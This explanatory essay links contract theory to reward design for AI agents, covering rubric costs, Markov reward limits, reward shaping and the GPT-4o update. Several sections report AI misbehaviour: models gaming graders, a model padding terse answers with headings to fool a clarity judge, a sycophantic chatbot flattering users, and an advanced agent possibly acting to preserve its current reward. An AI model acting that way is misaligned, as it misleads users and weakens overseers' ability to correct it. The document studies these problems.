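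Excessive thinking of this kind is unlikely with rewards, because a developer can change a robot's reward function without paying the robot to accept it. Developers are more likely to think too little, since one who bears a tenth of the damage gains only a tenth of the benefit from looking for its causes. Tirole finds that parties to a contract tend to specialise in looking for news that is bad for themselves or good for the other side. By the same logic, a developer has more reason to look for failures that would lose customers than for failures that would hurt bystanders.

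Patrick Bolton and Antoine Faure-Grimaud focus on the time that thinking takes. As Tirole summarises their 2005 paper, people who work out a complete plan in advance can react quickly to events, but they start later. They may therefore do better to start now and leave some cases until they come up. If deciding how a robot should handle a rare case would take $4,000 of work, and the case has a 1% chance of arising, postponing the decision reduces the expected cost to $40, plus the expected cost of any delay. Postponing suits a robot that can stop in front of a strange object and wait for instructions, but not one that has to act within a second. In their 2007 paper on contracts, Bolton and Faure-Grimaud add that two parties can agree about which action is best and still disagree about when to stop thinking and act.

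### Waiting to revise the reward

A designer may also release an agent with a reward they know is incomplete and plan to revise it later. Suppose the designer has listed twenty hazards, each of which has a 5% chance of arising and would cost $4,000 to cover. Covering them all costs $80,000. On average one will arise, so a designer who waits can expect to spend $4,000 covering it, plus the cost of the damage it does the first time. Waiting is cheaper if that damage costs less than $76,000.

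The 2008 version of Battigalli and Maggi's paper compares three ways to manage a recurring task. The parties can write a contingent clause once, rewrite a simple instruction whenever circumstances change, or start with a simple instruction and later replace it with a contingent clause. The contingent clause is more attractive if circumstances change often or the relationship will last a long time, because the parties don't have to keep describing the action. Starting simply and adding detail later can be best when describing circumstances is neither very cheap nor very expensive relative to describing actions. This could explain why the American natural gas supply contracts that Meihuizen and Wiggins studied in 2000 often gained contingent clauses over time.

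If an office rearranges its furniture once a year, adjusting its robot's reward by hand each time may be less work than building a general vase detector. If the furniture moves every week, building the detector is probably the better choice.

In Battigalli and Maggi's model, the parties see the circumstances before they write each period's contract, so a revision always comes in time. But a designer often discovers a gap only because it has caused damage, so the case for waiting then depends on how much damage can occur before the revision takes effect.

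This can change quickly as the number of robots grows. One robot that makes 100 runs a day meets a vase about every hundred days. Ten thousand such robots make a million runs a day and break 100 vases, which costs $20,000 a day. If a revision takes a week, the delay costs $140,000. A penalty that cost $4,000 to add could have prevented all of that loss. The fleet passes the break-even point of 200,000 runs in less than five hours.

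Waiting to complete the reward is also dangerous if the first accident is irreversible or nobody notices the damage. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe the choice between a more complete reward now and a better-informed one later as a natural problem for AI. They ask how risky it is to release a system when its designers could have learned more by delaying, but they don't offer an estimate. They also speculate that an advanced agent might try to preserve its current reward, in which case a plan to fix the reward later could fail completely.

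Some developers revise rewards constantly. People who build training tasks for language models told Epoch AI, a research group, that preventing models from gaming the graders takes extensive iteration on the tasks and their environments. But revising a reward during training can be expensive. *RubiCap* (2026), which trains models to describe images, has other models write a rubric for each image once, before training starts. According to the paper, rewriting the rubrics as the model learns would cost far more and slow down every training step, so it leaves this for future work.

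### Cheap drafting, expensive checking

Researchers have begun to report what their rubrics cost. Many of these rubrics are for testing models, but the same kinds of criteria also serve as rewards in training.

Paying experts to write detailed criteria is expensive. For *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours over five months to produce 3,108 accepted rubrics. At $100 an hour, each rubric cost about $29.50, while a language model wrote 823 rubrics for about $14, or 2 cents each. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) calls the cost of expert writing prohibitive and mentions a medical project in which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. *ProfBench* (2025), whose experts include physicists and chemists with doctorates, explains that such collections tend to be small because each task takes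 a long time and suitable people are hard to recruit.

Developers respond to these prices much as the cost-benefit rule would predict. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used language models to write its training rubrics for medicine and science, to avoid costly human annotation. In *RubiCap*, writing rubrics for 50,000 images cost $110.75, about a fifth of a cent each. A rubric that would prevent $5 of expected loss in one case is worth writing for 2 cents, but not for $29.50 of a clinician's time.

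Applying a reward can cost more than drafting it. For example, *Features as Rewards* (2026) estimated that checking a model's statements by web search would cost $344,064 over 300 training steps. Training adds a further cost. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that a model makes 64 attempts at each task, using half a million tokens (small units of text) per attempt at $15 per million tokens. At that rate, training on one task costs $480 per run, or $2,400 over five runs. Mechanize argues that saving money on the task itself is therefore a false economy. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the arithmetic does suggest that designers shouldn't consider drafting costs alone.

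When language models draft rubrics, people still need to check them. Language models drafted the rubrics for *PPT-Eval* (2026), a test of AI agents on PowerPoint tasks. This greatly sped up the work, but six experts reviewed the rubrics in two rounds, and the rubrics took about 150 hours of human effort in all. *Xpertbench* (2026) also started with drafts from language models. Experts then wrote the detailed criteria, at least one other expert reviewed each set, and senior experts checked about 30% of the tasks again.

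Rasmusen (2001), in *Explaining Incomplete Contracts as the Result of Contract-Reading Costs*, argues that contracts can leave circumstances out because added clauses are costly to read. He observes that it is fairly easy to add fifty pages to a contract but hard for the other party to be sure what they contain. In his main model, one party offers either a clause that benefits both sides or a misleading one that benefits only the writer. The other party can accept it, reject it, or pay to read it first. Writing costs only reduce the gains from a good clause, whereas even small reading costs can eliminate them. If readers expect every clause to be misleading, they reject them all unread, so nobody bothers to offer a good one.

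Rasmusen also considers a version in which some clauses are bad by chance, not by the writer's choice. This is closer to a language model drafting a rubric. Suppose a good criterion adds $10 to the value of a reward, a bad one does $40 of damage, and checking one takes $5 of an expert's time. Let γ be the share of drafted criteria that are good. Accepting a criterion unread is worth 10γ − 40(1 − γ) on average, while checking it and keeping it only if it is good is worth 10γ − 5. The designer should accept criteria unread if γ is above 87.5%, check them if it is between 50% and 87.5%, and discard them unread if it is below 50%.

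These thresholds don't depend on the cost of drafting, so reducing it from $29.50 to 2 cents doesn't change them. It does let the designer afford more criteria. If 90% of drafted criteria are good, the designer is right to accept them unread, but a reward with 1,000 of them will contain about 100 bad ones. An agent may find and exploit the bad criteria during training. If that raises the damage from $40 to $400 per bad criterion, accepting criteria unread makes sense only if more than 98.75% are good.

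Checking a sample takes less work than checking everything. Rasmusen shows that a reader who can commit to reading some fraction of clauses may deter misleading ones altogether. For example, suppose a misleading clause and a sincere one each cost the writer 1 to draft, but acceptance is worth 10 for the misleading clause and 8 for the sincere one. Reading one clause in five would then remove the advantage of misleading. But this works only because the writer fears being caught. If a language model's drafting does not respond to spot checks, reading a fifth of its criteria will find only about a fifth of the bad ones.

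Omissions are even harder to check for. An expert can read a criterion and see that it is wrong, but has to think of a missing criterion to notice its absence, which again takes searching. *RubricArmor* (2026) warns that model-written rubrics may omit essential criteria, and *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) found that generated rubrics can favour answers that go beyond the evidence over honest ones. A second language model could do some of the checking at low cost, but it helps only to the extent that it notices what the first one missed.

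### A chatbot that flattered its users

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model offered in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained how this happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI's shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

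This was partly an oversight and partly a choice. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, and the company's guidelines for its models discouraged it, but no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI's research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, was not yet part of that process either. OpenAI does not describe anyone weighing the cost of a sycophancy test against the likely harm and deciding to save the money, so the missing test looks like an oversight. The failure to foresee the combined effect of the changes on the reward looks like one too.

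Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI chose to launch the update because the standard evaluations generally looked good and so did a small user trial. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

The probability of sycophancy also depended on the rewards used in training. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so training on their approval probably made such answers more common. Experience with a model trained on different rewards was therefore a poor guide to the risk.

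OpenAI revised its decision quickly. It completed the release on Friday, 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. But 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so the update affected a very large number of conversations in just a few days. OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking future launches over problems like this, even if the usual measurements looked good.

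## Which rewards cannot be implemented even when the designer knows what is wanted?

OpenAI could build a test for flattery once it knew that its chatbot flattered people, but some rewards cannot be implemented even by a designer who has foreseen the circumstance and has the money to cover it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call these rewards "simply not implementable" given the state of the art, a description that covers several obstacles. Sometimes no reward function of the usual form ranks the possible behaviours as the designer does. Sometimes a suitable function can be written down, but nothing can measure what it depends on. And sometimes the designer can compute the right reward, but the agent receives it so rarely that it never learns to earn it.

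### Keeping to one side

Suppose a robot goes back and forth between two corridors and spends equal time in each. People can get used to a robot that always keeps left or always keeps right, but they bump into one that changes sides. The designer wants the robot to keep to the same side in both corridors, but doesn't mind which side it is.

A standard reward function assigns a number to each side of each corridor. In the first corridor, the reward is *a* for keeping left and *b* for keeping right. In the second, the rewards for the same choices are *c* and *d*.

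| Policy | Reward per round trip | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Left in both | a + c | Yes |
| Right in both | b + d | Yes |
| Left in the first, right in the second | a + d | No |
| Right in the first, left in the second | b + c | No |

The rewards of the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the rewards of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies scored higher than both unacceptable ones, the acceptable policies' total would be higher too, so no choice of numbers works. For instance, giving one point for keeping left gives 2 to the robot that always keeps left and 1 to a robot that changes sides, but 0 to the robot that always keeps right.

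Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, use a case with the same structure to illustrate a more general theorem. A Markov reward depends only on the current step (the state, the action and perhaps the next state), not on anything earlier. A designer might describe a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the sequences of states and actions an agent could go through. For each kind of description, Abel and colleagues prove that there are tasks and environments for which no Markov reward works. Reinforcement learning researchers commonly assume that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of some reward, and the theorem limits how simple that reward can be.

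Whether a reward can be implemented can depend on whether the designer needs all acceptable policies to score the same or only to score higher than the unacceptable ones. Suppose the robot only has to keep left in at least one corridor, so that three of the four policies are acceptable. Giving one point for each corridor in which the robot keeps left scores these three policies 2, 1 and 1, and the unacceptable policy 0. This is enough if the acceptable policies only need to score higher. But if all three must score the same, left and right must earn equal rewards in each corridor (a = b and c = d), and the unacceptable policy then gets the same score too.

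The designer of the corridor robot can also simply pick a side. Giving one point for every step on the left makes "always left" the best policy. Any single policy can be made optimal by giving one point for each correct action, but the designer must then know the correct action in every state, which is usually what training is supposed to find out.

To see whether such failures are rare, Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward function. Failures became more common as the acceptable policies in a set differed more from one another. These results suggest that the problem isn't confined to contrived examples, but they don't show how often designers run into it, because designers don't choose their goals at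 random.

When the designer knows the environment, an algorithm from Abel and colleagues can find a suitable reward function or report that none exists. It expresses the designer's requirements as linear inequalities, such as "this acceptable policy must score more than that unacceptable one", and searches for a reward function that satisfies them all. Its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

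Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single function that works in all of them, which is a problem when the designer doesn't know which environment the agent will face. A designer who uses one reward function in many buildings could therefore fail even after correctly foreseeing the conditions in every building.

### Adding memory

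If the state also records which side the robot kept to in the last corridor, the designer can give the robot one point whenever it keeps to the same side again. Both acceptable policies then earn a point in every corridor after the first, and a robot gets no point in a corridor where it changes sides.

Recording earlier choices in the state gives the agent a larger problem to learn. If each choice has two options, recording one doubles the number of states, and recording the last ten multiplies it by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The agent may need experience of many of these states before it acts well in them.

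A reward machine has a small, fixed number of internal states and switches between them when particular events happen. It needs less memory than a full history would because it records only what affects the reward. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), an agent must collect gold or platinum and then take it to a marketplace, where the agent earns a reward of 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum. The machine has to record which metal the agent collected, but not the route the agent took.

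*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) points out that ordinary reward machines are unsuitable for tasks that involve counting, and proposes a more powerful version. An ordinary reward machine has a fixed number of internal states, so it could not check whether a robot had returned as many tools as it borrowed if there were no limit on how many it could borrow.

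The machine also needs a signal when an event has happened. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026), most of these methods rely on a labelling function, supplied with the environment, to turn raw data into statements such as "the agent has collected gold". That is easy in a simulated mine, but in an office, a label such as "the robot has annoyed someone" would need a detector that may not exist. Adding memory can therefore make a reward possible to express while leaving the designer with no way to measure the events it depends on.

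Memory doesn't help with every goal. Suppose a designer will not accept any extra risk of injury, however small, for any number of boxes. If a box earns one point and an injury loses a million, the robot will accept any extra risk below one in a million to deliver one more box. A larger penalty reduces the risk it accepts but never brings it to zero. The designer's preferences violate continuity, one of the axioms John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used to show when a person's choices maximise the expected value of some number.

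*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares alternatives to ordinary rewards, including constraints, which an agent must satisfy while it pursues its reward, and lexicographic goals, which rank one objective strictly above another. Both can express preferences that Markov rewards cannot. But Markov rewards are popular largely because efficient planning and learning algorithms already exist for them, and a designer who adopts another kind of goal may lose some of that convenience.

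### What a court can verify

Contracts have a similar limit when payment can depend only on results. Suppose an employer pays a courier according to whether a parcel arrives on time. Strolling costs the courier nothing and succeeds 20% of the time, driving steadily costs $3 and succeeds 50% of the time, and racing costs $4 and succeeds 80% of the time. The employer wants steady driving because racing is dangerous.

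No bonus will make the courier drive steadily. A courier who strolled on half of all trips and raced on the others would also be on time 50% of the time, and would spend only $2 a trip on average. Whatever the employer pays for punctual and late parcels, this mixture is worth $1 more to the courier than steady driving, so either strolling or racing must also be worth more. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives the general rule, which Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Katz proved in 1991. Payments for results can induce an action if and only if no mixture of the other actions produces the same results at lower cost. Like the argument about the two corridors, this one depends on averages.

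The employer could avoid this problem by paying directly for steady driving, if it could prove how the courier drove. Economists distinguish between an employer who can't see the driving and one who can see it but can't prove it to a court. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016), which explains the work behind that year's Nobel prize in economics, gives the example of a researcher hired to develop a new technology. The parties may be unable to specify the invention beforehand, and afterwards may be unable to prove how good it is or how much it added to the company's profits.

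*Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (Hart and Moore, 1985) models the second difficulty. A buyer and a seller agree today to trade one item later. Before the trade, both learn what the item is worth to the buyer and what it costs the seller. Both can also see the events that determine these figures, such as strikes, exchange rates or a threatened war, but the events are too complicated to describe in a contract. In a dispute, a court can establish only whether the trade took place, how much the buyer paid, and what certain messages contained.

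Suppose they set a price of $10, with nothing due if there is no trade, and the item turns out to be worth $15 to the buyer and to cost the seller $12. Trading would create $3 of value, but the seller would lose $2, so the seller refuses. The contract can't include a penalty for refusing, because the court can't tell which of them backed out. In an earlier model by Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, which did not consider renegotiation, the trade would not happen. In Hart and Moore's model, the parties can revise the contract, and they agree on a price of $12.

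For an AI agent, the program that computes the reward takes the place of the court. A designer who watches a video of the robot can see that it frightened a visitor, but a program that receives only the robot's position and the number of boxes delivered cannot penalize the robot for this.

### When one part of the job is measurable

Rewarding only the parts of a task that can be measured can draw effort away from the rest, as Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) show in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. Their main example is paying teachers according to test scores. Tests measure basic skills fairly well, but not curiosity or creative thinking, and a teacher who spends more time on basic skills has less time to encourage the other two.

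Let B₁ be the value to the school of another hour spent on basic skills, and B₂ the value of another hour spent on creative thinking. Let k be the number of hours that the teacher takes away from creative thinking for each hour added to basic skills. If the test measures effort exactly, or the teacher doesn't mind risk, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus per hour of basic skills becomes

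α = B₁ − kB₂.

Suppose an hour of basic skills is worth $30, an hour of creative thinking is worth $40, and k is one half. The best bonus for basic skills is then $10, because each extra hour of basic skills also displaces $20 worth of creative teaching. It would be the full $30 if teachers had no other task. If creative thinking were worth $60 an hour, the best bonus would be zero, even though the test is perfectly accurate and basic skills are valuable. When the test is noisy and the teacher dislikes risk, the formula divides the result by a number greater than one, which weakens the incentive further.

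Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a building contractor whose courtesy and attention to detail nobody can measure. They assume that the contractor is willing to do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and doesn't care how to divide it between finishing on time and doing the job well. Any bonus for finishing on time then leads the contractor to put all their effort into speed. If a job done without care is worthless, the homeowner should pay a fixed wage with no bonus.

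Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to AI. A designer may think of "get coffee" as one task when it is two, getting coffee and not hurting anyone in the break room. With a self-driving car, it is fairly easy to reward a fast journey without speeding or crashing, but hard to reward the small courtesies that keep traffic moving. They suggest the designer may do better to weaken the reward for speed, or in some cases to leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward.

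The advice applies only partly to reward functions. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do some work without a bonus, so a teacher on a fixed salary still teaches and the contractor still builds. An agent that learns only from its reward has no such default behavior, and it learns nothing if every policy earns the same reward. The comparison is better for a language model that has already learned from human writing. It may explain its answers clearly before anyone rewards it for correctness, and rewarding correctness too strongly could make those explanations worse.

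Another of Holmstrom and Milgrom's conclusions, which carries over more easily to robots, is that an employer can encourage a task by paying more for it or by making competing activities less attractive. Rules can also replace bonuses when performance is hard to assess. This is one of their explanations for why firms restrict what employees do on company time. Similarly, the designer of the box-carrying robot could lock the showroom door. That would protect the vases without a vase detector, and the designer wouldn't have to decide how many points a vase is worth.

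### Answers that a program can check

Developers of language models call a reward "verifiable" when a program can check the answer, for example by comparing a final number with a known solution or by running tests on a piece of code. Contract theory uses the word differently. There, the enforcer who has to be convinced may hear expert witnesses and take a year to decide. A translator could lose a lawsuit over a bad translation, although no simple program can score it. A court could also find that code isn't what the customer ordered, even if it passes every automatic test.

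Checkable answers still create the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described. A program that compares final answers cannot distinguish sound reasoning from two mistakes that cancelled out, just as the court in Hart and Moore's model knows that no trade took place but not why.

Suppose a designer values a correct answer at 10 points and a clear explanation at 4. Training could lead a model towards either of two styles:

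| Style | Correct answers | Clear explanations | Value to the designer | Reward for correctness alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentences | 80% | 90% | 11.6 | 8.0 |
| Terse symbols | 82% | 30% | 9.4 | 8.2 |

If terse answers are correct two percentage points more often than clearly explained ones, a reward for correctness alone favours them. Even a designer who foresees this and knows exactly how much clarity is worth can't reward it with a program that only compares numbers, because such a program can't identify a clear explanation.

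A designer can ask a second language model to judge clarity. If the judge is accurate, the full sentences win by 11.6 to 9.4. But suppose the model learns to put headings and confident summaries around its symbols, and the judge now accepts 90% of these explanations as clear, though people can still follow only 30% of them. The terse style then scores 8.2 + 3.6 = 11.8 and wins again. The designer could not have foreseen this from the judge's average accuracy before training, because training rewards whatever exploits the judge's mistakes, and those mistakes can matter more the harder the designer trains against them.

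Rubrics can reduce such mistakes because a judge can check fairly easily whether a medical answer mentions the maximum dose, even if it has trouble deciding whether the answer is good. This is why *Rubrics as Rewards* could train models on questions in medicine and science that have no single correct answer for a program to check against. In contract theory's terms, a rubric lets the program that enforces the reward verify some of what the designer can observe.

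The rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues classified mostly reward an answer for containing something. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula implies that such a rubric should reward each point of content by less than it is worth on its own if adding points makes the answer less accurate overall. *ImpossibleRubrics* suggests that this conflict between content and accuracy is real, because overreaching answers could score higher than honest ones.

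A designer who cannot measure everything has to decide how strongly to reward what they can measure, and a better judge may justify a stronger reward. The best weights depend on how the judge fails as well as on what the designer values. For example, if a designer learns that headings fool the clarity judge, giving more weight to clarity would only encourage more headings, while giving less weight to correctness would weaken the pressure towards terse symbols.

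### Rewards that come too rarely

An agent can also fail to learn from a reward that is correct and easy to measure. Suppose a robot has to pass twenty junctions, each with two exits, and a wrong turn ends the attempt. It earns one point for reaching the far end, which is exactly what the designer wants, and nothing otherwise. A robot that turns at random will succeed about once in a million attempts (2²⁰), so at 1,000 attempts a day it would take almost three years on average to earn its first point. Until then, every attempt scores zero, so the robot can't learn which turns are right. If it earned a point for each correct turn, it could learn the junctions one at a time and would need only a few dozen attempts.

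Sparse rewards cause the same trouble for language models. Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at a problem and learns by comparing them. If it solves the problem 5% of the time, there is a 96% chance that at least one attempt succeeds. If it solves the problem 0.1% of the time, that chance is only 6%. In the other 94% of cases, every attempt scores zero, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. A reward that is good enough to train one model can therefore be useless for a weaker one.

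Designers often respond by adding rewards for intermediate steps. This is called reward shaping, and it can easily change what the agent is trying to do. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a football-playing robot that earns extra reward for getting the ball. Over a match, the rewards for touching the ball can add up to more than the reward for scoring a goal.

Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described a similar failure in a bicycle simulation in 1998. They rewarded the agent for driving towards its goal but did not punish it for driving away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. It collected rewards on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

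Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a condition that prevents added rewards from making it better for an agent to never finish its task. Klassen's (2016) slides on their 1999 paper, both titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, explain it with a bicycle that moves along a row of positions. Each move loses 1 point, except the last move, into the goal, which earns 100. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for every move forward. A move forward then earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the bicycle gains a point each time it goes forward and back, and can do better by never finishing. If a move back also loses an extra 3 points, going forward and back loses 2 points in total, as it did before the designer added anything.

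To apply this idea generally, the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which says roughly how promising the state is. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, a number that makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. If γ is 1, the agent simply gains the increase in potential when it moves to a better state and loses the same amount when it moves back.

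On a journey through states 1, 2 and 3, the extra rewards are then

[Φ(2) − Φ(1)] + [Φ(3) − Φ(2)] = Φ(3) − Φ(1).

The middle state cancels out, as intermediate states do on any route, so the total depends only on where the agent starts and finishes. If all routes end in the same state, shaping adds the same amount to every policy and cannot change which one is best. When γ is below 1, potentials far in the future are discounted to almost nothing, so the extra rewards add up to −Φ(start) on every route.

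According to the Brown University slides, the condition is necessary as well as sufficient if the designer wants shaping that is safe for every environment and original reward. In one particular task, other changes may also be harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out the full set of harmless changes for each task.

Choosing a good potential requires some knowledge of the task. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the total reward an optimal agent would expect from each state, but a designer who knew that would have little need to train an agent. A rough estimate can still help. In one of the 1999 experiments, an agent crossing a grid loses one point per step, and each move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. The potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8,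 so a square eight steps away has a potential of −10.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that for several learning algorithms this kind of shaping has the same effect as changing the learner's initial value estimates. The designer gives the agent a first guess about which states are good, and the agent can correct it through experience. A bonus that doesn't meet Ng, Harada and Russell's condition becomes part of the goal, and even experts sometimes write such bonuses.

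Safe shaping also preserves the original reward's mistakes. If the robot earns points only for boxes and the designer adds a potential based on its distance from the next box, the robot will learn faster to drive through the vase.

### What has changed since 2018

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attributed these omissions to the limits of existing methods, so fewer rewards should be impossible to implement as methods improve. In 2018 they pointed to inferring a reward from people's behaviour and predicting it from human feedback on a sample of an agent's actions as two ways around the limits. Since then, language models have learned to grade open-ended answers against written criteria. A designer who wants a medical answer to explain the risks of a treatment in plain words can now write that as a criterion and train on the grades, although the grading model will make mistakes.

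*Rewarding DINO* (2026) presents a model that predicts frequent rewards for a robot from camera images, so nobody has to program the intermediate steps by hand. It still has nearly all the difficulties described above. When something important is hidden, such as whether a closed drawer contains the right tool, two different situations can produce identical images, and the model then gives both the same reward. This breaks the guarantee for potential-based shaping, which assumes that the potential depends on the true state. In the paper's tests, two cameras usually captured the whole scene. A model with memory could in principle restore the guarantee. The training also does not teach the model to detect when the robot has succeeded, so a designer would still need another way to check that.

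Progress has been less even on the rewards that no Markov function can express. Better models don't change the arithmetic of the two corridors. Designers can get around this limit by adding memory or using another kind of goal. They have more tools for this than in 2018, but they have to recognise that they need them. In *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis that surveys many of the available methods, Roy (2024) concludes that none works for every application and that designers have to choose tools to suit each one.

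Some of what designers want to reward also lies too far in the future. A judge can assess today whether medical advice is accurate and clear, but not whether the patient will follow it and be healthier a year later. A developer could wait a year and reward the model for the result, but would get only one noisy score per patient, and would probably have replaced the model by then. In practice, the developer has to reward something that is available sooner and seems to predict better health, such as a doctor's opinion of the advice.

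## How far does the comparison with contracts hold?

Economists disagree about whether unforeseen circumstances explain why contracts are incomplete. Hart and Moore assume that the parties cannot describe future circumstances well enough for a court to tell later which one has occurred. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argue that this limit often doesn't matter, because people care about circumstances because of the payoffs, meaning how good or bad the results are for each person. If the parties can foresee the possible payoffs, they can base the contract on those and fill in the physical details once they know them.

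### Filling in the details later

*Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 1999) illustrates the idea with a research unit that tries to invent something for a customer. Neither side can describe the invention in advance, but both know that a successful one will be worth, say, $100,000 to the customer. They agree that the research unit will describe a technique when it has finished, and that the customer can then buy it for $80,000 or refuse it and pay nothing. The customer will buy a technique worth $100,000 and refuse a useless one, so the research unit earns $80,000 if and only if it succeeds, just as it would under a contract that described the invention in full.

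It is harder to write such a contract if the parties don't know in advance how much the item will be worth. The price then has to depend on what they report later, and a buyer who pays more for a more valuable item has a reason to understate its value. Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, gives a procedure that makes lying unprofitable:

1. The buyer announces what the item is worth, and the seller announces what it costs to make.
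2. The seller may challenge the buyer's figure. The buyer then pays the seller a fine and chooses between two offers, which the seller has designed so that a truthful buyer would choose the first.
3. If the buyer chooses the second offer, the challenge succeeds. If the buyer chooses the first, the challenge fails and the seller pays twice the fine to an outsider. Either way, the parties carry out the chosen offer and the procedure ends.
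4. If the seller does not challenge, the buyer may challenge the seller's figure in the same way.
5. If nobody challenges, they trade at a price equal to the two figures added together, plus a constant.

Suppose the item is worth $100 to the buyer, who announces $70. The seller challenges and offers either no trade or the item for $85. Someone who valued the item at $70 would prefer no trade, but this buyer gains $15 by taking the item and so reveals the lie. If the buyer had announced $100, no pair of offers could have exposed a lie, and the seller would have lost money by challenging. If the fine is large enough, both parties tell the truth and nobody pays it. The price also gives each party the full benefit of their own investment. If the seller's research makes the item worth a dollar more, the seller receives that dollar.

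Maskin and Tirole showed that, under certain conditions, such procedures give the parties the same expected payoffs as a contract that describes every circumstance. Economists call this the irrelevance theorem. It challenges only one of the three reasons for omissions, the failure to foresee circumstances, because Maskin sets drafting costs aside and accepts that facts a court cannot verify may still limit what the parties can achieve.

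One of its conditions also fails in the standard principal-agent model, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare with reward design. In Maskin and Tirole's example, a worker's widgets come out blue if the worker makes an effort and red otherwise. A contract that paid only for blue widgets would reward effort perfectly. But if the parties didn't foresee the colours, no later procedure can get them to reveal the colour, because it doesn't affect what either party wants. The worker's pay then has to depend on quality, which is partly due to luck.

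### Tearing up the contract

The procedures work only if the parties stick to them. In Tirole's example, the customer could refuse a useful invention and pretend it was worthless. The contract forbids any further trade, but both sides would gain from a new deal. If they split the gain equally, the customer pays $50,000 instead of $80,000. A research unit that expects this has less reason to work hard. Tirole shows that if the parties can't rule out a new deal, no contract in this example can give the research unit more than half the value of its invention.

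Maskin's procedure has a similar weakness. When a challenge fails, the seller owes money to an outsider, and the two parties would rather cancel that payment and share the money. But a buyer who expects a share may deliberately make a valid challenge fail. Ilya Segal built a model around the possibility of renegotiation, and so did Hart and Moore in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999), their reply to Maskin and Tirole. According to Maskin, these models contain so many possible states that no procedure helps, and the parties do as well without a contract as with one.

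Maskin answers that both models assume people are indifferent to risk. If the seller dislikes risk, a failed challenge can lead to a coin toss that decides whether the seller pays the buyer a large sum or receives the same sum. The seller will want to avoid the toss, but the buyer gains nothing from it on average and so has no reason to spoil a valid challenge. Maskin and Tirole add that the parties could prevent renegotiation by registering their contract publicly. The contract could let either party collect a large penalty by producing evidence of a second contract, which would give each a reason to inform on the other.

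Maskin and Tirole are criticising economic models in which people cannot foresee events but can still calculate what every contract and investment will be worth to them on average. They argue that anyone capable of that calculation could also use elaborate contracts to get around the inability to describe events, though they don't suggest that anyone should. But such a person is hard to imagine. A designer like this would know that there is a 1% chance of losing 500 points without ever having thought of vases. Tirole admits that he agreed to give a lecture on incomplete contracts without thinking through what it would be like, and Maskin concedes that it may be too much to expect real people to foresee their payoffs.

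### Asking the designer later

If the argument also applies to rewards, a designer may not need to list vases, sockets and walls in advance. The robot could stop when something new appears and ask the designer how much it matters. Designers have no obvious reason to lie to their own robots, so this arrangement could work without the challenges and fines.

But Maskin and Tirole assume that both parties learn the circumstances before anyone decides what to do. A robot that registers only its own position and the positions of the boxes cannot detect any other circumstance, so it cannot know to ask about one.

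Training on human feedback already works a little like this. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, in which people compare two answers from a language model and pick the better one. Nobody has to describe a good answer in advance. But developers then train a reward model on these choices and use it to score many more answers that no person has seen. For those answers, the reward is only a prediction of how people would have judged them.

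### Evidence from government contracts

Real contracts offer some evidence on whether uncertainty and drafting costs lead people to leave things out. In *The Efficiency of Incomplete Contracts*, Crocker and Reynolds (1993) studied pricing terms in the US Air Force's contracts for aircraft engines. They assume that a more detailed contract leaves less room for either side to take advantage of the other later, but takes more work to write. They conclude that the parties chose a level of detail that kept the total cost down.

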